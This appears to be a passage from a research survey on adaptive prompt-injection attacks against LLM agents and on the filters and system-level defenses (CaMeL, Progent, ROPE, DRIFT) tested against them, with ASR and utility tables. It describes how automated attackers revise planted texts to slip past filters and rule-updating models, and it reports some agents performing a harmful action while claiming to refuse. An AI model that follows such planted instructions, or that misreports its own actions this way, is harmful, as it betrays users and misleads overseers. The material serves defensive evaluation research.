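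Imitation made the agents worse at ordinary work, which may explain some of its apparent advantage over reinforcement learning in the table. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of user tasks before training and about 16% after it had imitated correct behavior on either RL-Hammer's or PISmith's texts. An agent that fails at most of what it tries will often fail at the attacker's task too.

PIPETTE also includes a training method meant to avoid this loss. The agent learns to check whether each action serves the user's request, and it gets feedback on individual words of its output as well as on the final result. With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of user tasks, compared with 62% before training. Tests of the complete system on three other models used the same two searches and 40 tasks. The stronger search broke 37 tasks on GPT-OSS-20B when it was undefended and 4 after training. On Qwen3.6-27B,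 it broke 28 before training and 2 after.

Both searches used an attacking model with only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions didn't mention PIPETTE, so it could adapt only through feedback. The stronger search broke most of the tasks on the undefended GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-27B, so the drop on those two models is probably real. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where it broke only 7 tasks before training and 1 after. But Hofer and colleagues saw a universal ASR rise about twelvefold when they gave the same search a better attacking model. Nobody has reported how PIPETTE's agents do against a stronger attacker with access to the paper.

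## Benchmarks with an attacker built in

Several benchmarks from 2026 include an automated attacker. The tester supplies an agent and a defense, and the software writes, tries and revises attack texts for that combination. Anyone can rerun such a test on a new model, which was hard with the attacks fitted by hand in 2025. If a benchmark also has a fixed attack text, comparing the two results shows how much the fixed text misses.

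### AutoDojo's attacker

Ma and colleagues released AutoDojo in June 2026. It adds an attacker to AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel workplaces, which together have 389 security cases. They left out the Workspace set because the agents they tested often failed on its long documents. In preliminary runs, the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases. AutoDojo can also run on the 60 longer tasks about shopping, GitHub and daily life in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

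The attacker controls one place where text can go, such as a hotel review or a transaction record, and has one goal. It has to write a single text that works on every user request that leads the agent to that place. If *C* is the set of those requests, and *s<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is 1 when text *x* makes the agent carry out the attacker's goal during request *c* and 0 otherwise, the score of the text is

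$$S_C(x)=\sum_{c\in C}s_c(x)$$

The attacker sees only this total and doesn't know which defense is running.

AutoDojo starts with texts from existing attacks, including AgentDojo's fixed text, and scores each one. In each round, a language model reads the best texts so far and their scores, suggests why some worked better than others, and writes one new text. AutoDojo plants the new text, runs the agent on all the requests and records the score. After six rounds, it returns the best text the model wrote.

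### Prompt-level defenses and filters

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five smaller commercial and open models. The table gives the ASR in AgentDojo for the six defenses that work on the prompt or filter what the agent reads. Reminder adds a sentence before each tool result telling the agent not to follow instructions in that result. DataFilter is a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove injected instructions. The last column gives the share of user tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed when there was no attack.

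| Defense | GPT-4o-mini, fixed | GPT-4o-mini, revised | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised | Utility, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 50.4% | 34.7% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 45.0% | 29.6% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 54.5% | 36.2% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 41.9% | 30.1% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 43.9% |
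| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 14.4% | 26.5% | 64.9% |

The fixed text showed that Reminder, spotlighting and PromptGuard protect these two models poorly, but it made the three stronger filters look better than they were. On GPT-4o-mini, switching to the revised texts raised the ASR from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. Protect AI also replaced PIGuard as the most effective filter. AutoDojo's gains were much smaller against the other four defenses, which restrict the agent's actions.

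The attacker needed little effort to find these weaknesses. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the ASR was already 26.0% after two rounds and reached only 30.8% after twelve. In Travel, however, most of the progress came after the sixth round. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro as the attacking model with either of two DeepSeek models lowered the ASR to 26.2% or 24.9%.

More feedback did not always help the attacker. When it could see which individual requests had led to a success, its ASR in Travel rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. But when Ma and colleagues also told it why each text had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores, its overall ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They found that the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent then ignored. An attacker with hundreds of attempts could presumably correct that mistake, but one with only six rounds has little chance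 to.

### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks into three groups by how much of the instruction the user leaves to material the agent reads. In the first, the user specifies the action and all its details, as in a request to change an address to one given in the request. In the second, the user names the action but leaves details to a document, as in a request to pay the bill in a certain file. In the third, the user leaves even the action to the document, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list.

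| GPT-4o-mini, revised texts | Fully specified (127 cases) | Details left open (238 cases) | Action left open (24 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |

Against PIGuard, the attack succeeded three times as often when the user left the action open as when the user specified it fully. A likely reason is that an agent working through a to-do list is supposed to act on the items it finds there. The attacker can add an item without writing anything that looks like a command to override the user, so a filter trained to spot such commands has little to detect.

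The 54.2% in the last column is 13 of 24 cases, and those 24 come from only four user tasks, so the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The groups also come from different workplaces. Travel, where attacks on PIGuard rarely worked, supplies 91 of the 127 fully specified cases and none of the open ones. If the type of request made no difference within a workplace, this mix would give an ASR of about 22% for fully specified requests and 31% for open ones. The measured gap, 17.3% against 54.2%, is much larger, so the type of request probably does matter, though by less than a factor of three.

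AgentDyn has 114 cases with an open action, from twelve user tasks. The pattern held for its GitHub and shopping tasks but not for its daily-life tasks, where attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 66% of the time for every type of request. Ma and colleagues suspect from the logs that agents in these tasks made similar tool calls for every type of request and so encountered the planted text in the same way.

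A user can't easily act on this finding. Spelling out every payee and amount would make the agent safer, but the user would then have to read the bill to find them, which is part of the work they wanted the agent to do.

### Fifteen attempts against frontier models

AutoDojo's main tests used small models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested three larger ones, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each as both attacker and defender. The benchmark has 21 scenarios. In one, the defender reviews conference papers and the attacker writes an author's reply to the reviewers. In another, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains a secret from an earlier user's session. The defender has no tools, so a program checks its written output for signs of a successful attack, such as the secret or a decision to accept the paper.

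The attacker has up to 15 rounds, and after each one it sees the defender's response and the checker's result. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Each of the nine pairings played every scenario five times, for 945 contests in total. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
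|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' ICML abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, a test that stopped after one attempt would have found almost no successful attacks.

The benchmark's design accounts for some of this pattern. Jain and colleagues adjusted the scenarios while writing them so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. Unadjusted scenarios might show a flatter curve.

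The rise could also come from repetition alone, with no learning. Three of 945 first attempts succeeded (0.3%). At that rate, 15 independent attempts would give an ASR of at most 5%, well below the overall 11.4%. But three successes are too few to estimate the first-round rate well, and the data are also consistent with a true rate of 0.9%, which would give an ASR of up to 13%.

Jain and colleagues tested this more directly in a separate experiment, which gave two attackers the same number of attempts, 15, on three scenarios. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's responses won 13 of 36 contests, while the one that could not see them won none. Many of the studies described earlier lack the second attacker as a baseline. The comparison shows that the first attacker's gains on these scenarios came from learning. The result depends heavily on one model, though, since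 Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins.

Resetting the defender each round also helps the attacker. In another experiment, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the defender had no memory, 17 when it remembered earlier rounds, and 8 when it also had instructions suited to a defender that remembers. If an agent handles each email separately, a stranger who sends several may face a fresh session each time. An agent that keeps a record of past messages could be harder to attack this way.

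The overall rates do not show the large differences between scenarios. In a larger follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the session secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. Gemini accepted forged review scores in 26 of 60 contests and Claude in none. The ranking of Claude and GPT-5.4 reverses under a broader checker rule that counts a protected item anywhere in the output, including inside a refusal, which raises Claude's ASR to 15.2% and GPT-5.4's to 10.8%.

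Jain and colleagues found that a prompt-level defense can help against an attacker that adapts. They added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main part of a document over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's wins fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270, although it could still revise its text after each failure. The paragraph stopped all attacks based on forged authority, which had succeeded in 23 of 90 contests, but had no effect on leaks of the session secret (18 of 45 both times). The attacker had no description of the paragraph, so one that had read it might have done better.

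### Injection tests made from ordinary benchmarks

Simulated workplaces for security tests are slow to build, and benchmarks of ordinary ability are now more advanced. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by turning existing ability benchmarks into injection tests. It does this with AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone and web apps; VitaBench, where agents serve customers of delivery and travel companies; and Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line.

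The software first runs the agent on a task without an attack and records what it reads and does. A language model then looks for text that an outsider could have written and proposes a harmful goal for that outsider. An attacking model writes a text to achieve this goal and revises it for up to 12 rounds. Finally, the software plants the best text in the original benchmark and runs the agent again from the start. From 50 tasks in each benchmark, the software produced 183 attacks for less than 40 cents per attack.

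MetaPI also defines an attack by who wrote the text and what that person is entitled to decide. A job applicant may describe their own skills, so a CV that exaggerates them is not a prompt injection, even if it changes the agent's decision. A CV that tells the agent to hire the applicant is a prompt injection, because applicants don't decide who is hired. Similarly, a company may set the amount on its own bill, but the sender of an unrelated email may not.

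AutoDojo has no such rule, which makes some of its successful attacks harder to interpret. In one of its published examples, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and text planted in the bill redirects the payment. If a criminal tampered with the bill, the user is a victim, but a careful human clerk might have paid it too. A better model might not help unless it could check the account against another source.

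The table shows MetaPI's results for agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. PromptArmor uses a language model to find injected instructions and remove them.

| Defense | AppWorld ASR | VitaBench ASR | Terminal-Bench ASR | AppWorld utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 45.9% | 44.4% | 82.5% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% | 24.7% | 22.2% | 73.6% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.8% | 80.4% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% | 43.5% | 28.9% | 77.1% |
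| MELON | 35.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% | 65.1% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 78.0% |

Wang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that none of the eight defenses they tested combines strong security with high utility. Each benchmark contributed fewer than 90 attacks, so gaps of a few points mean little. Still, sandwiching roughly halved the ASR on all three benchmarks. In contrast, the search by Nasr and colleagues got past sandwiching in at least 95% of cases on three of four models. Their search had up to 800 chances to succeed in each case, whereas MetaPI allows 12 rounds and scores a final run. MetaPI also makes it optional to describe the defense to the attacking model. These differences could explain most of the gap between the two sandwiching results.

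The final run makes MetaPI's figures more realistic in one respect. Between 71% and 76% of the attacks reached their goal at least once during the revision rounds, but the ASR in the complete runs without a defense was only 44% to 50%. An attacker who tests texts on a copy of the agent should therefore expect some to fail in use, because the agent may take a different path to the planted text or respond differently when it gets there.

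Attacks that changed an action the agent was already going to take, such as the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. Newer models were less vulnerable, but the ASR on AppWorld remained above 20% with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 or Kimi K3 running the agent. GPT-5.6 Luna had an ASR of only 29% as the attacker, compared with at least 50% for three other models, because it often refused to write injections, as GPT-5-mini had in the tests by Hofer and colleagues.

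### Forty vulnerable cases

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also compares fixed and adaptive attacks, using seven defenses and an undefended agent. For each, the researchers took the highest ASR of any fixed attack and the highest of any adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these maximums averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

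The two averages come from different sets of cases. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, chosen because the undefended agent was already vulnerable in them. A fixed attack would probably also have scored higher on those 40, so the choice of cases may explain part of the rise from 21.7% to 41.8%.

Comparing defended and undefended agents on the same 40 cases avoids this problem. Averaged over six adaptive attacks, the ASR on Qwen3-4B was 32.1% without a defense and 33.8% with PIGuard, so the filter gave no visible protection. Against fixed attacks on the full set, PIGuard had cut the average from 33.3% to 3.3%. Meta SecAlign kept some of its advantage, with an adaptive average of 12.5%. The researchers' own defense, RETA, trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. It had the lowest adaptive average, 2.9%, but none of the six attacks was designed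 to target it.

### Why fixed texts miss weaknesses

Developers train filters and models on collections of known injections, so defenses often learn to recognize the texts that testers use. A test with similar texts then measures how well the defense recognizes its training examples. The RETA paper shows that this learning can be narrow. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks together with texts from an automated attacker. The average ASR of fixed attacks left out of the training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the ASR of one family of them rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still broke 40% of the vulnerable cases.

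Attack texts also become less useful as tests over time. Li and colleagues think that companies have probably trained newer models, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, on AgentDojo's most widely used text, so they ran their main tests on older models. A year-to-year fall in ASR on that text may show only that companies know about it.

Even a new set of attack texts developed against one model can be a poor test of another. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences without letting the attacker revise them. The sequences succeeded again in 67.2% of trials on the same model and in 11.8% on the other two. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A benchmark built from the Gemini sequences would therefore have made GPT-5.4 look almost immune to attack.

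A weak defense can look strong when the model itself resists attacks. With no defense, AgentDojo's fixed text succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of the cases that Ma and colleagues ran, or one case in 389. Every defense therefore looked excellent on that model, and a company that chose a filter on this evidence could be badly exposed after switching to a cheaper model. With Protect AI in place, the rate was higher, at 2.8%. The filter removes only the sentences it flags, and the model may be less likely to recognize the remaining text as an attack than the complete text.

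Ma and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. PIGuard cut the ASR of the fixed text to zero but also reduced utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Revised texts still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with the filter in place, more often than the fixed text had without it.

### Tasks closer to real work

The tasks in a benchmark can make a defense look better than it is, as much as the attacks can. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions from third parties, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. A filter can therefore delete anything that looks like an instruction with little effect on how many tasks the agent completes.

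Every task in AgentDyn requires the agent to adjust its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. These changes made the strict filters perform very poorly. With no attack present, a GPT-4o agent completed 53% of the tasks undefended, 10% with PIGuard, and none with Protect AI. With PromptGuard, it completed 60% without an attack but only 21% under attack, because in this setup the filter discarded the whole tool result whenever it detected an injection.

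A filter can make an agent nearly useless without making it safe. When Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on AgentDyn's tasks, GPT-4o-mini with Protect AI completed only 1.7% of user tasks, but the revised texts made it carry out the attacker's task in 19.1% of cases.

Meta SecAlign was also somewhat weaker on the more realistic tasks, with an ASR of 1.9% in AgentDojo and 9.0% in AgentDyn, both measured with fixed attack texts. It still completed 53% of AgentDyn's user tasks under attack, far more than any agent with a filter. Li and colleagues describe AgentDyn's attacks as weak against the newest models and say they mainly aimed to measure whether defenses leave agents usable.

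Greater realism doesn't always raise the attack success rate. AgentDojo sometimes plants the attack in the main text of a friendly person's website, which few strangers could edit. AgentDyn puts it in an advertising banner instead, where an attacker could buy space. A model may be less likely to follow instructions in a banner than in the page around it, which would lower the success rate.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) copies real software most extensively, imitating more than 50 services in 14 fields, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker chooses both the text and where to put it, and it can combine several placements. Programs then check what happened in the simulated service, such as whether money moved. In tests where a third party attacked a well-meaning user, agents built with Google's development kit had an ASR of 55.7%.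 Claude Code, the most resistant agent tested, had an ASR above 25%.

These tests found weaknesses that a simpler benchmark would miss. Attacks hidden in tools or in add-on instructions the agent had installed worked more often than attacks in ordinary content such as emails. Some agents also carried out a harmful action and then said they were refusing to do it, so a judge that read only the final reply would have recorded a successful defense.

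DTap's large set of attacks is nonetheless fixed once someone downloads it. Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against a stand-in agent, then ran them on the others. Attacks transferred poorly between models in the replay experiment, so an attacker working directly on each agent might well have done better. Building the platform and the benchmark took a team of 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months, and preparing and checking the data cost $120,000 in model use. Replacing the attacks each time developers train on them would be expensive, although other groups could run the platform's attacker again.

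### When the revised attack does worse

Adaptive attacks sometimes do worse than fixed ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with spotlighting, AutoDojo's revised texts scored 36.2%, compared with 54.5% for the fixed text. The revised texts also scored lower on both models in the first table when the agent had no defense. The RETA paper reports a smaller gap in the same direction. On Qwen3-4B with spotlighting, the six adaptive attacks averaged 28.3% and the fixed ones 29.1%, even though the adaptive attacks had the advantage of the vulnerable cases.

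AutoDojo's rules are part of the explanation. The search starts with the fixed text but is not allowed to return it, because Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what newly written texts add. When nothing blocks a blunt command, it is often more likely than a subtler text to make the agent act. In the RETA comparison, the average includes weak adaptive attacks that a real attacker would abandon. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 57.5% of the 40 cases on undefended Qwen3-4B.

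A real attacker could try the fixed text first and keep it if it worked. For each place where text can go, that attacker's ASR would be at least the higher of the two results. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with spotlighting, the ASR would be at least 54.5%, and possibly more if the two kinds of text succeed in different places. Anyone using AutoDojo to judge a defense should therefore look at both figures, not only the one for the revised text.

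Even the higher figure is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because AutoDojo tries only a handful of texts, written by one model that doesn't know the defense. Its revised texts got past PIGuard in 4.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Nasr and colleagues got past the same filter in 71% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family. The two results don't conflict, since Nasr and colleagues' attacker had far more information and attempts.

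The other benchmarks have similar limits. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the success rate was still rising when the contests ended at round 15. Jain and colleagues also found that pooling three attacking models produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful texts as the best single model, though with three times as many contests. A tester with a fourth model or more rounds would probably have found more successful texts.

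### Uses of a fixed test

A fixed test can still show that a defense is bad. On GPT-4o-mini, PromptGuard let through a publicly available attack text in 54.2% of cases, which was enough to reject the defense for that agent without an adaptive attack. Testers can run the known texts first, which takes little compute, and reserve the more compute-intensive search for new attacks for defenses that pass.

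Fixed texts are also useful for checking repairs. When an adaptive attacker finds a text that works, developers can save it and run it again after every change to the agent. They should run it several times, because a single failure is weak evidence that a repair worked. The replayed attacks in *Adaptive Adversaries* failed about a third of the time even on the model they had originally worked against.

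Fixed attack texts also make some comparisons cleaner. Two defenses that face identical texts face attacks of the same strength, while an automated attacker's search may, by luck, go better against one defense than the other. Ma and colleagues ran each search once and report no confidence intervals, so small differences between defenses in their tables could be due to chance. Comparing defenses on fixed texts is fair only if neither has trained on them, which is increasingly hard to guarantee. Ma and colleagues have published AutoDojo's optimized texts, and once developers train on them, those texts will have the same problem as AgentDojo's originals.

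## Tests of defenses that restrict what an agent can do

AutoDojo's revisions to its planted texts raised attack success much less against system-level defenses than against filters. System-level defenses limit what the model can do if planted text fools it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the reference monitor, which J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every action a program attempts. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. In an agent, it sits between the model and its tools.

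### CaMeL and Progent on one task

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the guests of a networking event on 26 May and email the list to Dana, a colleague whose address the user gives. As in the earlier AgentDojo example, a stranger has planted text in the event's calendar entry telling the agent to send a greeting to an outside address.

CaMeL, published in 2025 by a team that included five of the researchers behind *The Attacker Moves Second*, splits the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing that the tools return (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). For this task it would write a short program that searches the calendar, extracts the guests' names and emails them to Dana. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the calendar entry. A second, quarantined model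 reads the entry and returns the names. This model has no tools, so the planted text can at worst make it return a wrong list. The planted text cannot add a second email to the program.

The interpreter also records where each value came from and checks every tool call against security policies. For example, a policy might forbid the agent from emailing private data to anyone who isn't authorized to read it.

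Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks its tool calls. A language model writes a list of rules based on the user's request. In this example, the rules would allow a calendar search for 26 May and an email to Dana's address, and Progent would block everything else. The agent still reads the whole calendar entry, including the planted text. If it tries to send the greeting, Progent refuses the call because the recipient doesn't match the rule, and returns an error message. The agent can then carry on with the user's task.

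The rules can change during the task. After a tool call, a language model decides, without seeing the result, whether the rules might need an update. If so, it reads the result and proposes new rules. A logic solver then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they wouldn't, Progent adopts them automatically. Otherwise it requires approval.

The task is much harder to protect if the list should go to the event's organizer, whose address appears only in the calendar entry. Anyone who can edit the entry can then substitute another address, and neither CaMeL nor Progent can determine whether the address is genuine. CaMeL's program would use whatever address the quarantined model extracts, unless a policy forbids it. Progent would have to allow any recipient from the start, or add the address to the allowed recipients after reading the entry.

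### Guarantees and their assumptions

CaMeL guarantees that text returned by tools cannot add steps to the plan, a property Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. If the plan contains a choice, the text can still influence which branch the program takes. It can also change the data used in each step, so protection against a false address depends on CaMeL's policies.

Progent's guarantee concerns permissions. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow. Progent adopts new rules *P*′ without approval only if

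$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore shrink but not grow. The initial rules may still be wrong, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the protection depends heavily on correct and complete rules. It adds that planted text may lead the update mechanism to loosen them. The solver would detect the loosening, but a careless user could still approve it.

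*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense designed for tasks that depend on information the agent finds along the way. ROPE lets the agent choose its own steps and checks only sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment. Before the task starts, a language model called the router reads the request and decides which sources may supply each value. The trusted sources are the request itself, messages from people whom the user named and whose identity the platform has verified, and protected fields in the user's own records. If the user asks the agent to reply to Lily, ROPE accepts an address from Lily's verified email but not one from a web page.

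Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that a parameter guarded this way can never receive a value found only in text an attacker could write. The proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly, that the user's records contain only trusted values, and that the list of dangerous tools and parameters is complete. Rewording an attack also cannot change ROPE's decision about a given value, because the check ignores untrusted text.

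Many harms fall outside these guarantees. Planted text can make an agent mislead its user in a written reply, without any tool call. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no extra permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one legitimate product over another. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels, in which private information leaks through the program's behavior, such as whether it stops with an error. All of these designs treat the user's request as trusted, so they fail if an attacker tricks the user into pasting the attacker's text into it.

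Fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE in 51 cases across AgentDojo, AgentDyn and four models, but its proof doesn't cover any of these cases, so the guarantee held even though the ASR was above zero. In 23 of them, the agent's reply to the user recommended the attacker's hotel. In 21, the agent put harmful content, such as a phishing link, into a message to a recipient the user had chosen. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value come from text that an attacker could write.

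Conversely, a defense can have a low ASR that its guarantee does not explain. Progent cut the ASR of GPT-4o in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, but Shi and colleagues measured this while automatically approving every request to expand the rules, to represent a careless user. The rules can then grow without limit, so the 1.0% is an experimental result that does not follow from the guarantee. They also excluded two injection tasks that promote a hotel, because these are outside their threat model. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, the ASR fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so careful review may be practical.

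### How hard anyone has tried to break them

Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have validated these defenses only on fixed benchmarks, which had also made twelve defenses look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Their abstract overstates this, and the paper later acknowledges exceptions. For example, Shi and colleagues had tried three adaptive attacks on Progent. Two used hand-written texts aimed at the model that updates the rules, and the third came from an automated search. Narisetty and colleagues read the results as showing that the ASR stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%, even with automatic approval.

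*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tests its defense against adaptive attacks. The defense has a planner that writes an expected sequence of tool calls from the user's request, a validator that judges departures from the plan, and an isolator that removes suspicious instructions from tool results. On GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 1.35% with the standard attack, 2.05% with a hand-written attack on the isolator, and 1.97% with an automated attack search.

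The warning still applies to the quality of the evidence. In these cases the developers attacked their own defenses with a few methods, much as the developers of thirteen image-classifier defenses had done before Tramèr and colleagues broke them.

Narisetty and colleagues then attacked Progent themselves. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to run the agent and write the rules, and tested eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces. Their adaptive attack used a single hand-written template that presented the attacker's action as a routine part of the task, so that the model updating the rules would allow it. The table gives averages over three runs, with utility measured under the standard attack.

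| Workplace | ASR, no defense | ASR, Progent, standard attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defense | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack, but the adaptive result is weak evidence of robustness. With 40 Slack cases per run, the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% amounts to fewer than three cases. The three runs agreed closely, so the test is repeatable on those tasks, but other attacks might still succeed. The Workspace figures don't help the comparison because the undefended agent already resisted every attack there.

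An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one was probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it, but they did not check this by running the same text against the undefended agent. The attack was adaptive only in that its writers knew Progent's design. They did not revise it after failures. They acknowledge most of these limits and name attacks that use only permitted actions as the next thing to test. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds its security tools on this kind of defense.

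### Where learned components gave ground

AutoDojo supplies the feedback that this test lacked, but its attacker isn't told which defense is running. The table shows the results for the four system-level defenses on GPT-4o-mini, with utility measured without an attack.

| Defense | AgentDojo ASR, fixed | AgentDojo ASR, revised | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn ASR, fixed | AgentDyn ASR, revised | AgentDyn utility |
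|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 46.7% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 15.2% | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 3.6% | 7.7% | 18.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 0.0% | not tested | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 43.3% |

DRIFT weakened the most. Its AgentDojo ASR rose from 2.6% to 6.4% (from 10 to 25 of 389 cases), and it at least doubled on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested. They attribute this to DRIFT's use of a language model to judge, during the task, whether instructions in tool results conflict with the user's request. This check is in effect a filter, and an attacker can reword a text until a filter accepts it. In CaMeL and ROPE, the component that approves an action never reads the attacker's text, so rewording it does not affect the approval.

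Progent falls between the two because a language model reads tool results and proposes changes to the rules, but fixed software enforces them. The revised texts did better than the fixed one on three of the five models and slightly worse on the other two. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate rose from 1.5% to 3.6%. Differences this small may be due to chance.

The effect can be much larger on other models. When Ma, Xiao and colleagues used AutoDojo on AgentDyn with Qwen3-235B, a large open model, DRIFT's ASR rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. They found that revision made almost no difference to ROPE, but the same lead researcher developed AutoDojo and ROPE, so an attack by an outside team would be a more convincing test.

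A learned component can weaken a defense even if it never sees an attack. ROPE's router reads only trusted text, but it can still choose rules that are too loose. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, ROPE loosened two of the default rules, and the ASR on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDyn was 0.3%. With Gemini 3 Flash, it loosened 67, and the ASR rose to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any rule brought the ASR to zero with each of the cheaper routers, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks, compared with 36.7% with Opus.

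CaMeL's ASR reached 1.8% on GPT-5.4-mini, with both fixed and revised texts, and every successful attack was in the Travel workplace. Most of these successes probably came from one Travel injection task, which counts an attack as successful if the agent merely recommends a certain hotel.

AutoDojo's figures understate what a determined attacker could do to DRIFT and Progent. Its search was much shorter than the one Nasr and colleagues ran. Ma and colleagues also ran the two defenses on a cheaper model during the search and on GPT-4o in the final test, so the attacker had practiced against a slightly different defense. More attempts would probably help an attacker against DRIFT's judge, but they should not help one add a step to a CaMeL program unless the software has a flaw.

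### The cost in completed tasks

An agent that does nothing has an ASR of 0%, so ASR needs to be read alongside utility. In AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no user tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute this to its fixed plans, which suit open-ended tasks badly. CaMeL also needs detailed policies for each workplace, which is why Ma and colleagues did not run it, so the AgentDyn result may partly reflect a lack of preparation. With Progent, the agent completed only 6.7% of AgentDyn's tasks and still carried out the attacker's task in 12.7% of cases.

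Li, Liu and colleagues added DRIFT's parts one at a time to GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo and showed that much of the lost utility comes from deciding too early what the agent may do.

| Parts in use | Utility without attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 1.4% |

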